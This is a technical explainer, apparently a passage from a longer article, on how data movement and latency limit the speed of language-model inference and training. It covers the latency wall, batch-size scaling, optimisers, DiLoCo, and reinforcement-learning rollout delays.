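Speculative decoding divides everything, so its gain multiplies with the others as long as drafting stays cheap. Changes to the model or its precision mostly shorten one term each. The next table applies them to Llama 3 70B on 64 H100-speed chips connected by one switch, with 2.4 microseconds per exchange. The last column adds 2 milliseconds of overhead inside the chips, the earlier estimate for 80 layers. Speculative decoding is 2.7 times as fast here, as with four guesses drafted in one pass:

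| Change | Reading and exchanges only | With overhead |
|---|---|---|
| None, 16 bits | 955 tokens/s | 330 tokens/s |
| Parallel blocks | 1,170 | 350 |
| 8 bits | 1,400 | 370 |
| Parallel blocks and 8 bits | 1,910 | 400 |
| Exchanges completely hidden | 1,510 | 380 |
| Speculative decoding | 2,580 | 890 |
| Parallel blocks, 8 bits and speculative decoding | 5,170 | 1,070 |

Without overhead, parallel blocks and lower precision together double the speed, slightly more than their separate gains multiplied. Once one term is shorter, the other makes up more of what remains. With the overhead, they add only about 20%. (Parallel blocks would probably reduce the overhead as well, and so would having fewer layers, but the table leaves this out.)

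The savings from methods that shorten the same part of the running time don't simply add up. If the exchanges already happen entirely while the chips do other work, halving their number saves no more time. Faster exchanges also leave less time for a new design to save. At two bytes per weight, the exchanges in the tests by Zhang and colleagues must have taken at least 14 microseconds each to account for 30% of the time. If each took 2.4 microseconds, removing them all would make the model at most about 7% faster on eight H100s, instead of 43%.

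Hiding an exchange also requires the chips to have enough other work to do while it runs. At 8 bits on 64 chips, each step of Llama 3 70B involves only about 2 microseconds of reading, slightly less than an exchange takes. A delay of one step would therefore no longer cover the whole exchange, but a delay of two steps, which Kog uses, still would.

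## Does data movement also cap how fast a model can be trained?

Data movement does cap training speed, but the cap is far above anything a company is known to have trained. Chips process millions of tokens at once in training, so they have much more work to share than when they write a single answer. But the weights change in small steps that must happen one after another, and in each step the data must pass through all the layers in order. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, for a three-month run on the GPUs of the time, data movement starts to leave much of the hardware idle above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, and that above about 10³¹ the run can't finish in time on any number of GPUs.

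### One update after another

To update the weights once, the GPUs run all the tokens in a batch of text through the model in parallel, as in prefill. (In training, the batch size is the number of tokens used for one update.) This forward pass predicts each next token. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. The software uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly. It can't start the next batch until then, because that batch's gradient depends on the new weights.

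The forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes four. Training a dense model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a given number of operations, which makes the total about 120N².

At today's model sizes, an update takes so long that fixed delays of microseconds hardly matter. Training a model with 405 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, in batches of 4 million tokens, takes about 2 million updates. In a three-month run, each update can take 3.9 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a dense model from 2023, took an A100 about a millisecond, roughly a hundred times as long as the fixed delays.

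### Combining the four ways of splitting

Developers split a training run by data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, usually several at once. Each method requires different exchanges:

| Method | What the GPUs exchange | How the total traffic per update grows |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all the weights, once per update | With the number of weights and of copies |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, in every layer | With the batch, the layers and the square root of the number of GPUs sharing a matrix |
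| Pipeline parallelism | Token states, between stages | With the batch and the number of stages |
| Expert parallelism | Token states, in every layer | With the batch and the layers, but hardly with the number of GPUs |

Combining the methods reduces traffic because the number of GPUs is the product of the separate splits, so each split can stay small. Falcon-180B was trained as 64 copies, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 GPUs, or 4,096 GPUs in total. With 4,096 copies instead, the GPUs would have exchanged 65 times as much gradient data. For a very large dense model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a cluster 16 times as big should have twice as many copies, twice as many stages and four times as many GPUs per matrix.

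A pipeline also needs the batch in pieces, or most stages would have nothing to do. With p stages and m pieces, each stage is idle for

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

of the time, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 pieces. A newer schedule removes this idle time by postponing the part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for. It still needs about twice as many pieces as stages, so each GPU handles few tokens at a time.

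### Why bigger clusters waste more of their hardware

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as many weights in the same three months. Under the Chinchilla law, the model also needs ten times as much training data, so training takes 100 times as many operations and therefore 100 times as many GPUs. If the batch size stays the same, there are ten times as many updates, and each involves ten times as much work. Each GPU then does a tenth as much work per update as before, in a tenth of the time.

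Small pieces of work are less efficient because, as in Steinhardt's calculation, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data to move. On an H100 with one byte per number, arithmetic and memory transfers take equally long when multiplying square matrices with about 900 rows. For smaller matrices, the memory transfers take longer. Transfers between GPUs also come to take longer than the arithmetic as the pieces shrink. This traffic is lowest when each GPU's piece is a cube, with as many tokens as it has rows and columns of weights, so a fixed batch size soon becomes a constraint.

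Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a given run. They define the first threshold as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

| GPU | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100 because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth between the two. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would train a dense model with about 13 trillion weights and would need 2.6 million H100s for three months, even at their full 16-bit rate.

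The simulator is optimistic in some ways. Its GPUs never fail, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model always spreads tokens evenly among the experts.

### The latency wall

Above the first threshold, a developer can still train a bigger model by buying more GPUs, though the GPUs will be idle more of the time. This stops working when each update becomes so short that fixed delays take up all of it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article about the same research, derives this limit, the "latency wall", in a few lines.

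A model with N weights trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20N/B updates, so in a run of length T each update can last at most TB/(20N). Each of the L layers has two multiplications, and each multiplication and its exchange take at least a time t, however many GPUs share the work. The data goes through the layers once forwards and once backwards, so an update takes at least 4Lt. The run can finish only if

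$$4Lt\le\frac{TB}{20N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\le\frac{TB}{80\,L\,t}$$

Epoch AI uses 9 microseconds for t, about half of it for the shortest possible multiplication on an A100 and half for the network. With 120 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and three months, or 7.9 million seconds, this gives

$$N\le\frac{7.9\times10^{6}\times4\times10^{6}}{80\times120\times9\times10^{-6}}\approx3.7\times10^{14}$$

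That is roughly 400 trillion weights, so 120N² is about 2 × 10³¹ operations. The run would consist of 1.8 billion updates of 4.3 milliseconds each. In Erdil's simple model of inference, Llama 3 70B also takes 4.3 milliseconds to write one token. The matching figures are a coincidence, but both limits arise because a pass through the layers takes some minimum time.

Delays start to waste hardware somewhat earlier. To keep every stage of a long pipeline busy, the GPUs have to process many small pieces per update, which triples the number of sequential steps. The largest model is then a third of the size and takes a ninth of the operations to train, or about 3 × 10³⁰ by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate.

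The 9-microsecond figure may be too low for present software. It allows 18 microseconds per layer in each direction, but in the fastest tests of Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s, exchanges and overhead inside the chips took about 31, partly because an ordinary layer has four multiplications in sequence instead of two. If the backward pass had the same delays, the wall would be at about 5 × 10³⁰.

The number of operations grows with the square of N, so every quantity in the formula has a squared effect. Either doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers quadruples the largest possible run. The first threshold depends on batch size and the number of layers in the same way.

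The wall also depends on the assumed ratio of 20 tokens per weight. For a given batch size and number of layers, the wall is a limit on the number of training tokens, here about 7 quadrillion. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per weight to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per weight, the largest model would have a tenth of the weights, and the wall would drop to a tenth as many operations. Using fewer than 20 would raise the wall, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the model would be worse for the same amount of computation.

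### How large can a batch be?

A larger batch helps only as long as it makes the gradient more accurate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains this limit by the noise in the gradient. A small batch's gradient is mostly noise, so doubling the number of tokens makes each update about twice as useful. Once the batch is large enough, its gradient nearly equals the true one, and more tokens add almost nothing. The change comes roughly at the batch size where noise and signal are equal. In the paper's simplest formula, that size is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components divided by the squared length of the gradient.

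For a whole run, they found that the number of updates S and the number of tokens D needed to reach a given quality roughly satisfy

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

The minimum S applies to an enormous batch, and the minimum D to a very small one. They define the critical batch size as the second minimum divided by the first. The costs of other batch sizes follow:

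| Batch size relative to critical | Updates relative to minimum | Tokens relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Training at ten times the critical batch size uses more than five times as many tokens as training at the critical batch size, but reduces the number of updates by less than half.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, including image recognition and the computer game Dota 2, and could predict the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch size rose during training as the models improved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better language models can use larger batches too. Their baseline lets the batch grow as the sixth root of the number of operations, or equivalently the cube root of the number of weights. The number of layers grows almost as fast, so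 the two effects nearly cancel. Including both, Epoch AI puts the wall at about 7 × 10³¹ operations.

Later experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows faster. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. With the same data, larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones, but when they trained one model for longer, its critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens (exponent 0.47). In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras got an exponent of 0.46 with different data, model design and training settings.

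When Epoch AI put the result from Zhang and colleagues into its model, the first threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula for a model's final error that treats the batch size and the number of updates separately. It gives the batch size with the lowest error for a fixed amount of data, which is usually smaller than the critical size. Schaipp also lists a 2024 formula from DeepSeek. For a run at the first threshold, with 260 trillion tokens, the formulas give:

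| Source | What the batch size means | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Assumed critical size | 27 million |
| Schaipp | Lowest error | about 100 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% more tokens than necessary | about 110 million |
| DeepSeek | Lowest error | about 700 million |

According to the table for McCandlish's formula, a batch that needs 20% more tokens is only a fifth of the critical size as originally defined, so the third row is conservative. A batch of 110 million tokens instead of 27 million would raise both thresholds about 16-fold. But applying these formulas here requires extrapolating a long way. The longest runs that Zhang and colleagues used for theirs had about 25 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the amount here. Schaipp's formula is also suspect because, on one of two datasets, it implies that a large enough model could predict text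 almost perfectly, which isn't possible.

Even with these larger batches, the number of updates keeps growing with the amount of data. In Schaipp's formula, it rises as the number of tokens to the power of 0.43, so ten times the data means 2.7 times as many updates. The formula also has a separate term for the number of updates, and increasing the batch size can't reduce that term.

Developers already use bigger batches than the baseline assumes. DeepSeek reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a batch size of about 63 million tokens for most of the run. With that batch size instead of 4 million tokens, the calculation above would put the wall at about 4 × 10³³.

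A developer can also start with small batches and enlarge them as the model improves. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical size during the training of OLMo, a family of open models. In models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. When the batch started small and grew, the smaller model needed 43% fewer updates than in the original run and ended with a slightly lower error. If that saving held at the largest scale, it would triple the number of operations at the wall. But the levelling-off suggests that much longer training may not always allow much larger batches.

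### Newer optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. Most recent language models used AdamW, which scales the change for each weight separately. Newer optimisers, such as Muon and SOAP, also account for how the weights within a matrix interact. This makes each update more effective when the gradient is accurate, as it is with large batches.

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on a model with 150 million weights, measuring how many updates each optimiser needed to reach a fixed error. The number stopped falling at a batch of about 4 million tokens with AdamW and kept falling until about 12 million with Muon and SOAP, although the gains had become small by then. A batch three times as large would raise both thresholds ninefold. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs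 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, and that this advantage holds or grows with larger batches.

Abreu and colleagues also tried the Gauss-Newton method, which takes the interactions among all the weights into account. With a batch of 240 million tokens, it reached the target in 54 updates, compared with 292 for SOAP. As it stands, though, the method wouldn't help with the latency wall, because each update took about 1,800 small steps of Muon, run one after another. The total number of sequential steps was therefore far higher than with SOAP. They present the method as a target for approximations that need less computation. A version that considered each layer separately needed 78 updates, which suggests that an approximation could get most of the benefit.

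### Shallower models, longer runs and rarer exchanges

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how many layers a large model needs, so they fitted a curve to the models in the Chinchilla study, in which the number of layers grows as the number of weights to the power of 0.27. The curve still fits later models well. It gives 120 layers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126, and 63 for the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, when the model has 61. If developers could stop adding layers as models grow, the wall would recede by several orders of magnitude. This probably wouldn't restrict the batch size, since Zhang and colleagues found that widening a model and deepening it had the same effect on the critical batch size. It is uncertain how good such models would be, as it is for the shallow models that Kog and others have built for fast inference.

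Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods would overtake them. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

The last option is to let groups of GPUs work separately for longer. In ordinary data parallelism, all the copies exchange gradients at every update. In DiLoCo, each copy makes many updates on its own data before the copies combine their changes. Combining every 100 updates cuts the traffic between them by about 99%. Tests in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) suggest that quality doesn't have to suffer. The paper predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than ordinary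 training above several billion weights, and runs with 4 and 10 billion weights confirmed this.

DiLoCo mainly helps with the first threshold, where slow links between servers are part of the problem. It does little about latency directly, because even in ordinary training the copies exchange gradients only once per update, while the delays behind the wall occur in every layer, inside each copy. DiLoCo could still move the wall by allowing larger batches. In the same tests, the best batch size was larger with DiLoCo and grew with the number of copies. Doubling or quadrupling the batch considerably reduced quality in ordinary training but had little effect with DiLoCo, even with one copy.

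The next table shows how far each change would move the thresholds. The rows on batches, layers and run length use Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple formulas, and the hardware rows use their simulations of dense models on H100s:

| Change | First threshold | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| Batches four times as large | 16× | 16× |
| Half as many layers | 4× | 4× |
| Nine months instead of three | 9× | 9× |
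| All delays cut to a tenth | 5× | 100× |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 20× | no change |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the delays | 2,500× | 100× |

Faster links and lower latency help much more together than separately, because once one improves, the other soon becomes the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that anything like present technology could cut latency to about a tenth of its current level at best. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of GPUs since 2017.

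### Is the first threshold three years away?

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about three years. Its own figures imply about four. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so runs had to grow 400-fold, and they were growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year.

Since then, the largest known run has grown tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and it puts the growth rate at about 5 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in late 2027, three years after the forecast was made. However, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the record in mid-2026. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, the same growth rate would put the date in early 2029. Larger runs may well exist, since the leading companies publish little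 about their training.

Training runs so far have been too small for their reported utilisation to provide much evidence about the threshold. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives utilisation of 43% of the theoretical maximum on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with 16 million tokens per batch in both cases. This small drop is expected, because each GPU gets half as much work per update in the larger configuration. A run at the threshold would need more than a hundred times as many H100s.

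The date for reaching 2 × 10²⁸ operations therefore still looks about right, perhaps slightly early. But utilisation probably won't collapse then, because batches are larger than the baseline assumed, runs are getting longer, and the groups of chips joined by fast links have grown well beyond eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that special high-bandwidth links between servers, which NVIDIA already sold, would raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ operations.

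Cost may limit training runs before latency does. At the rental price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, 10³⁰ operations on H100s would cost over a trillion dollars. A run large enough to reach the latency wall would cost at least 20 times as much. Cheaper chips will lower these figures, but a developer would still need a very large amount of money to get there.

### Waiting for long answers

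Reinforcement learning has made latency matter in training again much sooner. Developers use it after the main training run, particularly for reasoning models and agents. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the software changes the weights to make good answers more likely. In the simplest arrangement, each update waits for the last answer to finish.

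Generating an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 2,000 seconds at 50 tokens per second. If each update has to wait for an answer that long, a three-month training run has time for at most about 3,900 updates, however many GPUs it uses. At 500 tokens per second, it has time for ten times as many.

Several groups have measured how much of each training step goes to generating answers:

| Source | Model or setting | Share of time |
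|---|---|---|
| Gholipour et al. | Qwen3-32B | 49% |
| Gholipour et al., longer answers | Qwen3-32B | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 to 71% |
| *TAILROLL* | Up to 16,000 tokens per answer | 62% |
| *BatchGen* | General estimate | 60 to 80% |

The first two rows come from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Gholipour et al. replayed requests from a real Microsoft service and lengthened the answers for the second test. The other three sources also date from 2026. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of answers typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

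Only part of this time depends on single-stream speed. In the *TAILROLL* (2026) test, generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step. At 40 tokens per second, the longest answer would have taken only about 410 seconds. Most of the generation time must therefore have gone to serving many requests on limited hardware, which more GPUs could speed up.

Single-stream speed matters most at the end of each round, when only a few long answers are left. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured that half of the answers were finished after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the last one took 88. The GPUs spent almost two thirds of the time on the last 1% of the answers. Agents have the same problem, partly because they also wait for tools. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest of a group of coding tasks took more than four times as long as the median.

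During this last stretch, most of the GPUs are idle, so splitting the model over more of them takes little capacity away from other work. *BatchGen* (2026) starts with each GPU or group of GPUs handling its own requests, then switches to tensor parallelism and 8-bit weights once no more than eight answers remain and they exceed 40,000 tokens. In its tests, these last few answers took up 30 to 80% of the generation time. The switch shortened generation by only 5 to 10%, though the gain grew with the length of the answers. *TAILROLL*, which also targets the slowest answers, cut generation time by 34% and the whole step by 22%.

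Developers can also avoid the wait by updating the weights while the model is still writing the long answers. The model then learns partly from an older version's answers, which can make training less stable if the versions differ too much.
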